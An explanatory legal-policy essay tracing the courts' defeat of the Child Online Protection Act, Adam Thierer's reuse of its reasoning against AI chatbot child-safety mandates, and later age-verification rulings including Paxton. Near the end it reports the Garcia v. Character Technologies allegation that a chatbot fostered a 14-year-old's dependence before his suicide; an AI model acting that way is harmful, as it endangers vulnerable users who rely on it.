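# The Court Defeat of the Child Online Protection Act and Adam Thierer's Case Against AI Content Mandates

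## What COPA required and why the courts blocked it

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that parental tools and education are better than government rules on what AI systems may say to children. He cites the Child Online Protection Act (COPA), which Congress passed in 1998 to keep sexual material on the web away from children. Federal courts never let the government enforce it, largely because software that parents could install seemed to work at least as well and restricted less speech.

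### What the law punished

COPA's core provision applied to anyone who knowingly put "harmful to minors" material on the World Wide Web for commercial purposes, knew its character, and left it open to minors. Violators faced a fine of up to $50,000, up to six months in prison, or both. Intentional violations carried an additional fine of up to $50,000 for each day, and the government could also seek civil penalties. The provision remains in the U.S. Code under *Restriction of access by minors to materials commercially distributed*. COPA is separate from COPPA, the children's privacy law enacted the same year.

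"Harmful to minors" is a legal category of sexual material that adults have a right to see but that the state may keep from children. Congress's definition, quoted in full in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), covered everything legally obscene, plus any material that met three conditions. First, the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the material as a whole was aimed at the "prurient interest" of minors, meaning a sexual response. Second, it showed or described sexual acts, or a lewd display of the genitals or the female breast, in a way that was patently offensive with respect to minors. Third, as a whole it lacked serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for minors. A minor was anyone under 17. Congress based most of this wording on the Court's 1973 obscenity test in *Miller v. California*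 and added the phrases about minors.

COPA applied only to material posted for "commercial purposes", but it defined the term broadly. The law covered publishers that regularly posted such material as part of their business and hoped to profit, even if they never did and even if the material was a sideline. It exempted internet providers, search engines and companies that merely hosted other people's pages. Congress had professional pornographers in mind, but COPA's challengers included the online magazines Salon and Nerve, the condom retailer Condomania and Powell's Bookstores.

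A publisher could escape conviction by showing that it had restricted minors' access in good faith. It could do this by requiring a credit card, debit account, adult access code or adult identification number, by accepting a digital certificate that verified age, or by taking any other reasonable measure that the technology allowed. This was an affirmative defence, which the publisher had to raise and prove after prosecutors brought the charge. Justice John Paul Stevens of the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out in 2004 that even a site that complied fully might have to defend itself in court.

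COPA was Congress's second attempt to keep minors from sexual material online. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 had made it a crime to send "indecent" messages to people under 18 over the internet, or to display "patently offensive" ones where minors could see them. The Supreme Court struck down those provisions in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) because the government had not shown that they were the least restrictive way to protect children. As the Department of Justice later explained in its *Mukasey v. ACLU* petition, Congress responded by writing COPA to cover only the web and not e-mail or chat rooms, only publishers seeking profit, and only material that met the three-part definition.

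COPA was still a content-based law, meaning that it applied to speech because of its subject or message. American courts presume such laws invalid and normally apply strict scrutiny. Under this test, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit described it in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Mukasey* (2008), the law must serve a compelling interest, fit that interest narrowly, and be the least restrictive means of advancing it. A less restrictive means limits less speech and achieves the government's goal at least as well. Intermediate scrutiny, an easier test, requires the law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The courts that weighed COPA's means used strict scrutiny, although in 2025 the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a state age-verification law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The COPA litigation was about the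 law's means, since nobody disputed that protecting children from sexual material was a compelling interest.

### The first injunction and the quarrel over community standards

The challengers sued on October 22, 1998, the day after COPA became law. On February 1, 1999, Judge Lowell Reed of the federal trial court in Philadelphia granted them a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a law until trial if its opponents seem likely to win. Reed thought filters might protect children at least as well as COPA without its burden on adults and site operators. A filter is software on the user's side that blocks chosen web content, and parents can switch it on or off. The evidence for this was thin because neither side had told the court how often filters blocked too much or too little.

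The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, upheld the order in 2000 for a different reason. Because a web page reaches the whole country, the court reasoned, a law that relied on "community standards" would in effect make publishers follow the standards of the least tolerant community. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in 2002. It held that reliance on community standards did not by itself make COPA substantially overbroad, meaning that it did not by itself restrict too much protected speech. The Court called the scope of its decision "quite limited" (quoted in Wisconsin Law Journal, 2002). It did not decide whether COPA was too broad for other reasons, too vague, or able to survive strict scrutiny. The justices in the majority gave different reasons for the ruling, and Stevens dissented.

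The injunction stayed in force, and the case went back to the Third Circuit. In 2003 that court upheld the injunction again, this time on nearly every available ground, and the government appealed once more.

### The 2004 ruling

On June 29, 2004, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the preliminary injunction by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote the majority opinion, joined by Stevens, David Souter, Clarence Thomas and Ruth Bader Ginsburg. He considered only whether Reed had abused his discretion in concluding that the challengers would probably win. Under that standard, a close constitutional question is enough to uphold an injunction.

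Kennedy reasoned that because COPA restricted speech by its content, the government had to prove that the alternatives its opponents proposed, such as filters, would be less effective than the law. Showing that filters had flaws, or that COPA would do some good, was not enough. Kennedy acknowledged that filters block some harmless pages and miss some harmful ones, but the government had offered no evidence of how they compared with COPA.

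Filters restrict less speech than COPA, and this was the easier half of the comparison to establish. COPA regulated publishers, which affected everyone who might visit their sites. Filters act "at the receiving end". With filters, adults without children don't have to show a card or give their names, parents can turn the software off, and nobody faces prison for publishing.

Kennedy also argued that filters might protect children better than COPA. One witness had estimated in 1999 that 40 percent of harmful-to-minors content came from overseas. COPA would not keep children from that material, and American publishers could move abroad to avoid the law, whereas a filter can block a page wherever it comes from. Filters could also cover e-mail, and some minors could pass an age check with their own credit cards. Kennedy cited the findings of a commission that Congress had created in COPA. In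 2000 it had scored filters run by internet providers at 7.4 for effectiveness and filters on home computers at 6.5, compared with 5.9 for adult-identification services and 5.5 for credit cards. These were ratings rather than measurements, and the differences were modest, but they were awkward for the government, which had to prove that filters were less effective than COPA.

The government also argued that filters were not a real alternative, because Congress could not make families use them. Kennedy replied that Congress could encourage their use by giving schools and libraries strong incentives, as it already had, and by promoting filters to industry and parents. He relied on *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), in which the Court had preferred letting parents block sexual programming to imposing a blanket restriction on it. In his reading, COPA rested on the premise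 that parents "lack the ability, not the will" to supervise.

The Court sent the case back for trial without ruling that COPA was unconstitutional. The government could still prove at trial that COPA was the least restrictive means. Reed's findings were more than five years old, and in that time the number of internet hosts had grown from 36.7 million to 233.1 million. Kennedy thought that leaving the injunction in place during the trial would do little harm, while lifting it might scare publishers into censoring themselves.

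Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor. He accepted strict scrutiny and thought that COPA passed it. He wrote that filters were part of the status quo, since they already existed when Congress acted, and children were seeing pornography anyway. In his view, filters were less restrictive than COPA only in the sense that doing nothing always restricts less than doing something. He thought a court should ask whether adding age screens to filters would protect children significantly better than filters alone.

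Breyer was sure that COPA would protect children in ways filters did not. He argued that filters that worked from key words could not tell an obscene picture from the Venus de Milo, and that they cost a family about $40. They also depended on parental supervision, yet more than 28 million school-age children had both parents, or their only parent, in the work force, and at least 5 million were home alone at some point each week. Many would spend the afternoon with a friend whose computer had no filter. Filters also blocked much valuable material, as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the lead challenger, had itself complained to Congress in 1998. Even if every foreign site ignored COPA, the law would still reach the other 60 percent.

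Breyer weighed this against a burden he considered modest. He read the three-part definition as covering legal obscenity and very little more, because material that is meant to arouse teenagers and has no serious value for any of them will seldom have serious value for adults. Storing a card number or password cost a site 15 to 20 cents, and an adult could buy an identification number for less than $20 a year. Congress could in theory encourage filtering by giving every family a free computer with a filter installed and hiring people to train the parents, but he argued that the Constitution did not require the government to disprove such "magic solutions". Congress had drafted COPA to meet each criticism in the 1997 ruling, and Breyer asked what law could pass the test if this one failed.

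Kennedy objected to using the status quo as the baseline because any restriction adds something to it, so a test that began there could justify any restriction. Breyer fairly replied that courts would still weigh burdens and alternatives. He was less convincing on encouraging the use of filters, because a serious public effort to put them into homes was not part of the status quo in 2004 and did not have to be a perfect solution. Justice Antonin Scalia, in a separate dissent, would have dropped strict scrutiny altogether because he thought the government could ban the business of commercial pornography outright.

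### The trial

The four-week trial in October and November 2006 produced a good deal of new evidence, though Breyer had doubted that a trial could. Reed (2007), in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Gonzales*, found that filters generally block about 95 percent of sexually explicit material, a figure he took from the challengers' expert, Lorrie Cranor. Reed also reports tests by two government experts, whose results show that the measured blocking rate depends heavily on which pages are counted.

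| Pages in the sample | Explicit pages from abroad | Explicit pages that AOL's filter blocked | Explicit pages that other filters blocked | Non-explicit pages that AOL's filter blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results for the most popular searches | 12.6% | 98.7% | 87.4–98.6% | 19.6% |
| Results for randomly chosen searches | 11.6% | 93.8% | 56.6–90% | 12.5% |
| Random pages from search engines' indexes | 44.4–55.8% | 91.1–91.4% | 39.8–87.6% | 22.3–23.6% |

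Reed relied on the last kind of sample, along with the challengers' own data, to find that about half of all sexually explicit sites were foreign. He set the two lower figures aside because they measured how often searches return foreign pages, not how many such pages exist. That choice is questionable, because children find pages by searching and Reed gave particular weight to popular content when he assessed the filters. A like-for-like comparison is less lopsided but still favours the best filter. If every American site had obeyed COPA and every age check had worked, the law would have covered about 87 percent of the explicit pages in the first sample, 88 percent in the second and between 44 and 56 percent in the third. AOL's free filter beat all of those figures, though the weakest filters did not.

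One weakness of the filters was overblocking. In the government's tests, the products wrongly blocked between zero and 32.8 percent of non-explicit pages. Reed found these rates unreliable because the testers could not always limit a filter to sexual content. AOL's setting for older teenagers, for example, also screened out violence, so a violent page that it blocked as intended could count as a mistake. A study for the government in another case had found overblocking rates of roughly 5 to 11 percent for three products. Reed thought underblocking was the greater concern in a case about keeping material from children, and parents could add a wrongly blocked site to the list of permitted ones.

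COPA's age checks fared much worse. Reed found no evidence of any product that reliably established a web user's age. The card associations' rules prohibited sites from using credit or debit cards for that purpose, and the government's expert conceded that cards could not verify age. The expert estimated that about 22 percent of 12- to 17-year-olds had access to an ordinary payment card, while the challengers said about half of all minors did. Banks would not process a card without a purchase, so free sites could not use cards at all. Other services checked a visitor's details against public records, but a child who knew a parent's name and address could pass the basic version. These checks cost 37 to 97 cents each. For Urban Dictionary, a free site with some 40 million visitors between January and October 2006, Reed estimated the total at $14.8 million to $38.8 million without a bulk discount.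 He also expected many adults to leave rather than identify themselves.

On March 22, 2007, Reed held COPA unconstitutional and permanently barred the Attorney General from enforcing it. He found that the law was not narrowly tailored to its purpose, that filters were less restrictive and more effective, and that the law was vague and overbroad. A publisher could not tell whether "minor" meant a sixteen-year-old or a small child, or whether judging material "as a whole" meant looking at one image, one page or an entire site.

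### The last appeal

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed on July 22, 2008. At oral argument, the government had restated Breyer's point by saying that Congress could take a "belt-and-suspenders" approach, with filters as the belt and COPA as the suspenders. The judges adopted the reply of the challengers' lawyer that if the belt works at least as well as the suspenders, the government may not prosecute people for not wearing suspenders. On this view, extra protection alone does not justify a second safeguard, at least when that safeguard carries criminal penalties for speech.

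Filters work only if parents use them, and the government pointed to a study in which only 54 percent did. The court answered that this was a 65 percent increase over a study four years earlier, and that parents who didn't use filters mostly trusted their children or saw no need to block anything. When the Department of Justice asked the Supreme Court for review in October 2008, it argued that filters had no effect at all for children in the roughly half of homes without them. It also argued that COPA should be compared with what the government could achieve by encouraging filter use, and that Reed had made no finding on whether encouragement would get more parents to use filters.

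This was the government's strongest remaining argument. Reed's 95 percent figure applies only when a filter is turned on. If only 54 percent of homes use one, filters keep very roughly half of explicit material from children at home. But the government had no comparable figure for COPA. Reed noted that nobody had shown how effective the law would be, and he doubted that prosecutors would use it much. Between 2000 and 2005, they had brought fewer than 20 obscenity cases that did not also involve child pornography or related crimes against minors. Because the government bore the burden of proof, the lack of evidence that COPA would be effective counted against the law.

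Reed and the Third Circuit held COPA unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court itself never did. It declined to take the case in January 2009, and a refusal of review is not a ruling on the merits and sets no national precedent. The Third Circuit's opinion binds federal courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but Reed's injunction bars the Attorney General from enforcing COPA anywhere in the country.

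## How Thierer argues from COPA to AI rules

Thierer began applying the COPA rulings to newer technology on the day Judge Reed struck the law down. He was then at the Progress & Freedom Foundation (PFF), a Washington think tank that he led for a time. He later moved to the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, where he was writing about AI by 2017, and then to R Street. His posts about COPA date from his years at PFF and his main statements on chatbots from his time at R Street, so readers have to piece together some of the connection between them.

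### What he took from the COPA case

Thierer published three posts on March 22, 2007, the day of the ruling. In *COPA Struck Down (Part 1)* (2007), on the Technology Liberation Front, a libertarian technology blog he wrote for, he complained mostly about waste. He wrote that the government had lost an "unbroken chain" of internet censorship cases and had spent "untold millions" on this one, money that could have paid for media literacy and online safety campaigns with lasting results. He gave no figure for the cost and no evidence of what such campaigns achieve. The chain was not quite unbroken, since in 2003 the Supreme Court had upheld a law that made libraries install filters if they wanted certain federal funds.

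*COPA Struck Down (Part 2)* (2007) is a selection of Reed's findings. Besides the 95 percent figure for filters, Thierer quoted findings that parents could set a filter to match their values and their child's age, that most internet providers offered one, and that installation took ten or fifteen minutes. He contrasted these with Reed's findings that age checks were unreliable and would reduce users' privacy. The quotations support his case, but he left out the evidence on overblocking.

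In *COPA Struck Down (Part 3)* (2007), Thierer applied the ruling to social networks. Several state attorneys general wanted the sites to verify users' ages, partly to protect children from predators, and legislators in Connecticut, Georgia and North Carolina had introduced bills. Thierer had just finished a paper that divided age verification into seven methods: credit cards, driver's licenses, birth certificates, biometrics, and vouching by parents, schools or other third parties. He thought credit cards and parental permission were the most likely choices, and he used Reed's findings to argue against credit cards. Minors can get them, and joining a social network doesn't involve a purchase or a delivery where someone could see the customer.

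This extension used only Reed's doubts about age checks, which applied to almost any website. His comparison with filters concerned sexual pages, and a filter that recognizes such pages doesn't stop an adult from messaging a child. Thierer also warned that technology was changing so fast that legislative solutions could soon be obsolete. A judge's factual findings can become obsolete too. Reed described the age checks on sale in 2006, and a court looking at later products might find otherwise.

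The case ended in January 2009, and Thierer responded with a Technology Liberation Front post called "Closing the Book on COPA". He was certain that legislators would soon try a "Son of COPA". If they were smart, he wrote, they would avoid centralized filtering mandates and age verification, which were legally risky. He considered public education legally safer, along with subsidies that put parental control tools in more homes and institutions. He thought such subsidies would almost certainly survive in court, and that probably nobody would sue. He added that he was not endorsing them.

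At PFF, Thierer and his colleague Berin Szoka built a general program on the same ideas. The Technology Liberation Front's *Celebrating the COPA Report Ten Years Later* (2010) traces it to the commission that Congress created in COPA. The commission had recommended public education, tools for consumers, wider use of existing technology and better enforcement of existing laws. In a 2009 outline of their libertarian philosophy, Thierer and Szoka wrote that "household standards" should trump "community standards". They meant that each family should decide what its children see, rather than the law setting one standard for everyone. Thierer's *Parental Controls and Online Child Protection*, a survey he compiled and updated at PFF, catalogued the tools families could use to do this.

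His prediction came true within the year. In November 2009 he reported on the Technology Liberation Front that Representative Bart Stupak, a Michigan Democrat, had introduced a bill requiring pornographic websites to verify that visitors were at least 18. Thierer called it the "Son of COPA" and wrote that the COPA litigation had shown mandatory age verification to be "unwise, unworkable, and unconstitutional". That claim was too strong, because the Supreme Court had never held COPA unconstitutional and the lower courts had ruled only on one statute and the technology of its time.

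He also cited five expert task forces that, by his summary, all found that age verification would not work, was unconstitutional and threatened privacy. The passages he quoted from them are milder. A 2002 National Research Council report said that every method inconveniences users, and that more reliable methods inconvenience them more. Britain's Byron Review of 2008 warned only against treating age verification as a "silver bullet", and it had no reason to consider the US Constitution. Together, the passages support a claim that age checks in those years were burdensome and imperfect.

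Thierer and Szoka's most careful use of COPA concerned COPPA, the children's privacy law. COPPA requires a parent's consent before a site collects personal information from a child under 13, and it applies mainly to sites aimed at young children. Some states had proposed raising the age to 17 or 18. Szoka explained the difficulty to a Senate subcommittee in April 2010, drawing on a paper he and Thierer had written. Sites for small children are easy to recognize, but sites for sixteen-year-olds look much like sites for adults. A law covering older teenagers would therefore push general sites into checking everyone's age, which would burden speech much as COPA had. Thierer made the same point that June. Because this argument doesn't depend on what the sites contain, it is easier to apply to chatbots than the comparison with filters.

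### What he says about AI

Thierer treats AI as the next stage of the internet, and he credits the internet's success to light regulation in the 1990s. In March 2025 he appeared on *A tech policy bonanza! The FCC, FTC, AI regulations, and more*, a podcast episode from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group. He said that legislators had introduced about 800 AI bills in the first 70 days of the year, and he called AI the next great "technology of freedom", a phrase from a 1983 book by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool. Nico Perrino, the host, objected that the 1990s had also produced the Communications Decency Act, which passed amid a panic about online pornography. Thierer acknowledged that the record had exceptions, including "the obscenity issues".

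In May of that year, Thierer also took this view to Congress, asking a House subcommittee for a moratorium on state AI rules to protect "interstate algorithmic commerce and speech". He argued that existing laws on deceptive business practices, civil rights and defective products already covered the harms people feared, and he would have let states pass new technology-neutral rules. After the moratorium failed, Thierer (2025) proposed in September that Congress instead override particular kinds of state AI law. He was open to some light federal rules, such as transparency requirements or tailored liability.

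Child safety takes up only a few lines of the September testimony. Thierer suggested that a federal working group could help states agree on standards and definitions for their child-safety policies. Where Congress let states take the lead, he said, it could encourage them to first consider "less-restrictive alternatives to regulation," such as AI training and education.

Thierer's wording resembles the First Amendment test that defeated COPA, under which a court strikes down a law if the government can't rule out a less restrictive means. But Thierer was advising states on the order in which to consider their options. He did not say that training works as well as regulation, and he did not mention the First Amendment in that passage.

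In an email quoted in Pluribus News' *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action*, Thierer predicted that 2026 would bring a "crazy-quilt" of conflicting state chatbot policies. He wrote that First Amendment challenges to the more onerous laws would follow and take years to sort out, but he did not say who would win.

Thierer did not mention COPA in either testimony or on the podcast, and neither did the other podcast guests. His statements reuse reasoning from his COPA posts without citing the case, so an argument from COPA to AI rules is a reconstruction from the posts and the statements together.

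### The argument step by step

The constitutional argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. What an AI system writes is speech that the First Amendment protects.
2. A rule about what an AI system may say to children is content-based, so courts must apply strict scrutiny.
3. Parental controls restrict less speech than such a rule.
4. Parental controls protect children at least as well.
5. Courts should therefore strike the rule down.

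Thierer also argues that government rules of this kind would do more harm than good even if courts upheld them.

R Street Institute's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* makes both claims openly. It criticizes a Senate bill that would require all chatbot users to verify their age and would keep minors away from AI companions, which are chatbots built for an ongoing, human-like relationship. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*.

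Thierer defends the idea that AI output is protected speech mainly by appealing to people's right to receive information. On the FIRE podcast, Perrino pointed out that programmers don't know what their system will produce, and asked about the public's freedom to access information. Thierer agreed that people's ability to "consume and receive more information" deserved defending. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), from the allied think tank TechFreedom, develops this into a legal argument. It cites the Supreme Court's many rulings that people have a right to receive ideas and make up their own minds about them, and argues that protection therefore doesn't depend on finding a human speaker.

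COPA's challengers did not need this step, because Salon and Powell's Bookstores were plainly speakers. An argument based on the reader's rights is also weaker when the reader is a child, because minors have a narrower right to receive some speech than adults do, as the "harmful to minors" category shows. It is stronger for the adults who would have to identify themselves before using a chatbot.

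Whether a rule is content-based depends on how legislators write it. COPA restricted speech by subject, in its case sexual material, and a law forbidding chatbots to discuss sex or suicide with minors would do the same. A law that keeps minors off a type of product, whatever the conversation is about, is harder to classify. The R Street Institute, citing Andy Jung of TechFreedom, argues that the GUARD Act is not content-neutral because it would block minors from a great deal of protected speech. That reason is not enough by itself, because a law can block a lot of speech without singling any out by subject. The amount blocked still matters under either level of scrutiny, since it shows how heavily the law burdens speech.

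The claim that parental controls restrict less speech is the strongest part of the argument. A parent who turns on a control affects one household, and adults without children are unaffected. Under the GUARD Act, as the R Street Institute describes it, every user would have to do something like scan their face or upload government ID. These are much the same objections that Thierer took from Reed in 2007.

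Allies disagree, however, about whether lawmakers or companies should decide to offer parental controls. In Techdirt's *Don't Ban Kids From Using Chatbots*, Jung suggests that lawmakers could require AI companies to provide parental controls, or to install strict safeguards against sexually explicit conversations with young users. He presents both as less restrictive than a ban. A content mandate is a legal duty that settles what an AI system may say or to whom. A duty to block sexual conversations is a content mandate, but a duty to provide parental controls is not, because it leaves the choice to parents. Thierer warned against filtering mandates in 2009, and R Street now prefers tools that companies offer voluntarily. But courts can also count a law requiring such tools as a less restrictive means, so a legislature could still regulate after a court struck down its ban.

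The premise that parental controls work at least as well as mandates has the least support. Thierer could quote a finding about filters made after a four-week trial. For AI, the R Street Institute lists companies that have recently released safety controls, including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It calls these tools preferable to mandates but gives no measurements of how well they work.

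If nobody knows how well parental controls protect children who use chatbots, that might not matter in court, because strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the government, as it did in the COPA case. But legislators have no such rule when deciding how to vote. For them, the uncertainty is a reason to be cautious about relying on parental controls as well as about replacing them.

Even if the premises hold for a sweeping ban, some AI mandates could survive in court. Ari Cohn, FIRE's lead counsel for technology policy, said on the FIRE podcast that he worried about a law "just good enough to make challenging it very difficult". Perrino had suggested that the Communications Decency Act was so badly written that courts could easily strike it down, which produced a strong precedent. Cohn's worry is reasonable, since Congress wrote COPA more narrowly than that law and defeating it took ten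 years. R Street itself now concedes that courts allow age-verification mandates in narrow circumstances, such as limiting access to adult websites, which were COPA's main target.

### The policy argument on its own

Thierer's policy claim does not depend on this constitutional reasoning. A law can be constitutional but unwise, as he implied in 2009 when he called subsidies legally safe but declined to support them. The R Street Institute explicitly separates the two questions. It argues that even if the GUARD Act were constitutional, a ban would do more harm than good, because lawmakers are focusing on a small number of terrible cases and ignoring the benefits. It cites a Pew Research poll in which a majority of American teenagers said they use chatbots, and more reported a positive effect on their lives than a negative one. It also expects children who grow up with AI to be better prepared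 for work.

The poll is relevant to a ban on all chatbots, but it provides little evidence about AI companions, which the GUARD Act would bar minors from using. What most teenagers report is also a poor guide to rare, severe harm. A rule limited to companions could preserve most of the benefits R Street describes.

R Street would instead leave decisions to parents and have government provide education. It supports the AWARE Act, a House bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission produce educational material on companion chatbots, and it recommends an Idaho law on teaching schoolchildren how generative AI works and how to use it safely. R Street says parents will "always" be better equipped to judge how much supervision a child needs. That may be true of attentive parents. But Justice Breyer's objection to filters in 2004 was about children whose parents were at work or whose friends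 had no filter, and educational material on chatbots does less for those children than a filter would.

The R Street Institute defends parental choice through voluntary tools, and it does not support every law that gives parents a say. It opposes the App Store Accountability Act, which would require a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, because app stores would first have to verify the age of every mobile device user. R Street had already called this approach "doomed" on practical as well as constitutional grounds in *No, conscripting the app stores doesn’t solve the problems with age verification*, published in February 2025.

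The cost of litigation is the policy argument that changed least between 2007 and 2026. Thierer complained in 2007 of the millions spent on COPA, wrote in 2009 that every dollar spent defending another age-verification law was a dollar lost to education, and predicted years of lawsuits over chatbots. R Street likewise warns of "protracted litigation" if Congress passes its online safety bills. COPA illustrates this risk, since the government defended it for a decade and never enforced it. But governments can defend a law and still pay for education, and the argument is much weaker if the law is likely to survive in court.

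## Whether the COPA rulings still protect chatbots after the 2025 Paxton decision

For two decades, the 2004 COPA ruling was the Supreme Court's most recent decision on keeping children from sexual material online. On June 27, 2025, the Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check their visitors' ages.

### What the Court decided

In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed H.B. 1181, which Texas enacted in 2023. It applies to commercial websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors, under a definition much like COPA's. These sites must verify that each visitor is at least 18, using government-issued identification or records of transactions such as a mortgage. Texas can seek up to $10,000 for each day a site fails to comply, and up to $250,000 more if minors access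 the site as a result. At least 21 other states had similar laws.

The trial judge had blocked the law on grounds similar to those in the COPA case. He applied strict scrutiny and found that encouraging parents to install filters would restrict less speech. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, lifted the order and asked only whether the law was a rational way to protect children. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three, using a test stricter than the Fifth Circuit's but more lenient than the trial judge's. Justice Clarence Thomas, who had joined the 2004 majority against COPA, wrote the opinion.

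Thomas began with the undisputed power of states to keep harmful-to-minors material from children. He reasoned that the power to set an age limit includes the power to demand proof of age, as it does for alcohol, fireworks and handgun licences. He concluded that nobody, adult or child, has a right to see this material without first proving their age. Adults have a right to see it afterwards, and Thomas accepted that the check burdens that right. But he called the burden incidental to a rule about minors, and incidental burdens on speech get intermediate scrutiny. His model was a 1968 decision that upheld a ban on destroying draft cards, even though the ban also stopped people from burning them in protest.

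He also worried that applying strict scrutiny here would, in practice, endanger the laws that make shops check identification before selling pornography, which nobody seriously challenges. By his count, the Court had only once found that a law triggered strict scrutiny under the First Amendment and passed it.

Thomas did not overrule the 2004 decision but distinguished it, mainly by classifying COPA as a ban. Because COPA made age verification only a defence, prosecutors could indict a site that checked every visitor, whereas Texas has to prove that the site failed to check. He added that both sides in 2004 had agreed on strict scrutiny, so the Court did not have to decide which test applied, and that it had been reviewing a temporary order on a five-year-old record. The internet had also changed. Two in five American households had internet access at home in 1999, while 95 percent of teenagers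 had access to a smartphone in 2024.

Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She called COPA "a near-twin" of the Texas law, since both covered the same category of speech and both let a publisher avoid liability by checking ages. The Court had used strict scrutiny in four such cases, and in one of them, the *Playboy* decision of 2000, it had said that content-based burdens on speech face the same test as bans. She thought the difference between a defence and an element of the offence would matter only when a jury found the evidence evenly balanced. She found Thomas's central step circular because it defined the adult's right as already including the burden the adult was challenging.

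Kagan's reading of the precedent is stronger. COPA's defence did expose honest publishers to trial, but the 2004 majority raised that point in discussing the harm of letting prosecutions begin, not in choosing the test. The Paxton majority's rule is still the law, and it removes the argument that defeated COPA. The websites told the Court that Texas could encourage parents to install filters, or have internet providers block adult content unless a household asked for it. Thomas replied that this would not matter "even assuming these approaches are equally or more effective", because intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive means.

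Kagan's dissent also gave filters little support. She would have required Texas to prove that no less restrictive means worked as well, but she thought the state might well succeed, because filters might not "equal, or even approach" age verification in effectiveness. Judge Reed had found the opposite in 2007. Congress could now rewrite COPA on the Texas model and expect it to survive.

### How far the ruling reaches

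On a narrow reading, *Paxton* covers only sexual material that minors have no right to see. FIRE's *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* stresses that the decision rests on a new category of "partially protected speech". Thomas supplied the best support for this reading. In a footnote, he agreed with Kagan that for fully protected speech, a burden gets the same level of scrutiny as a ban. He also cited, without criticism, a 2011 case in which the Court applied strict scrutiny to a law against selling violent video games to minors.

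Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, reads the decision more broadly and also argues that chatbots get weaker speech protection. Parts of the opinion support his broader reading. Thomas described age checks as an ordinary way to enforce any age limit, listed about a dozen examples unrelated to pornography, and wrote at length about how much the internet had changed since the COPA case.

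But his examples only show that a state may check ages where it may set an age limit. Texas may keep a 16-year-old from buying whisky or pornography, but under current law it may not keep the same teenager from reading about history or arguing about religion, so in those cases an age check has no valid limit to enforce. The narrow reading is therefore better for most of what a chatbot says, and the COPA reasoning still holds there, though mostly not for sexual conversations with minors.

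Courts can also apply the easier test, intermediate scrutiny, without relying on *Paxton* if they find that a law limits how a product works regardless of what people say on it. This route matters more than *Paxton* for chatbot laws because few of them are limited to sexual material.

### What lower courts have done with social media and app stores

Judges have disagreed about laws that restrict minors' use of general websites. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a law requiring age checks and parental consent for social media accounts while a challenge continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In November a federal appeals court let Florida enforce limits on accounts for children under 16 because it thought the law was probably content-neutral.

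Challengers won the next few rulings. On December 15, 2025, a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law that banned social media features that companies know can have harmful effects. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that the judge found the law prohibited too much protected speech. That month a federal judge in Austin also blocked a Texas law requiring app stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. He compared the law to making every bookstore check its customers' ages at the door. Texas appealed that ruling.

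In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia (2026) blocked a Virginia law that set daily time limits on minors' use of social media. The state had defended the law as a reasonable restriction aimed at addictive features. DLA Piper's *Virginia’s social media time‑limit law for minors blocked* (2026) traces the court's analysis to *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about platforms' own speech rights.

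The states did better that summer. In June the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio over its social media law for minors. Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*, a collection of Techdirt posts, treat the ruling as a predictable result of *Paxton* and complain that age verification is spreading far beyond pornography. In August a federal court in San Jose refused to block a California law that keeps personalized feeds from children unless a parent consents, and limits them to an hour a day by default. According to Masnick in *Edward davila stories*, the judge held that the First Amendment protects a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. Masnick is a determined critic of these laws, but he has little reason to exaggerate his own side's defeats.

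*NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reported in November that NetChoice, the technology trade group behind many of these challenges, has sued over New York's SAFE for Kids Act and a Vermont law. A company can no longer count on the COPA precedent to stop an age-check requirement, although the rulings don't allow all such requirements. The California ruling is the most worrying for chatbot companies because it treats what an algorithm selects as something less than speech. A chatbot company would have to persuade a court that what an algorithm writes is different.

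### Whether chatbot output is speech at all

If a chatbot's words are not speech, neither strict nor intermediate scrutiny applies, and a legislature needs only a rational basis for restricting them. The best-known ruling on this question came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of its chatbots. The company asked the federal court in Orlando to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

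In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She did let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. Her preliminary ruling, made as a trial judge, didn't decide that chatbot output is unprotected. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it.

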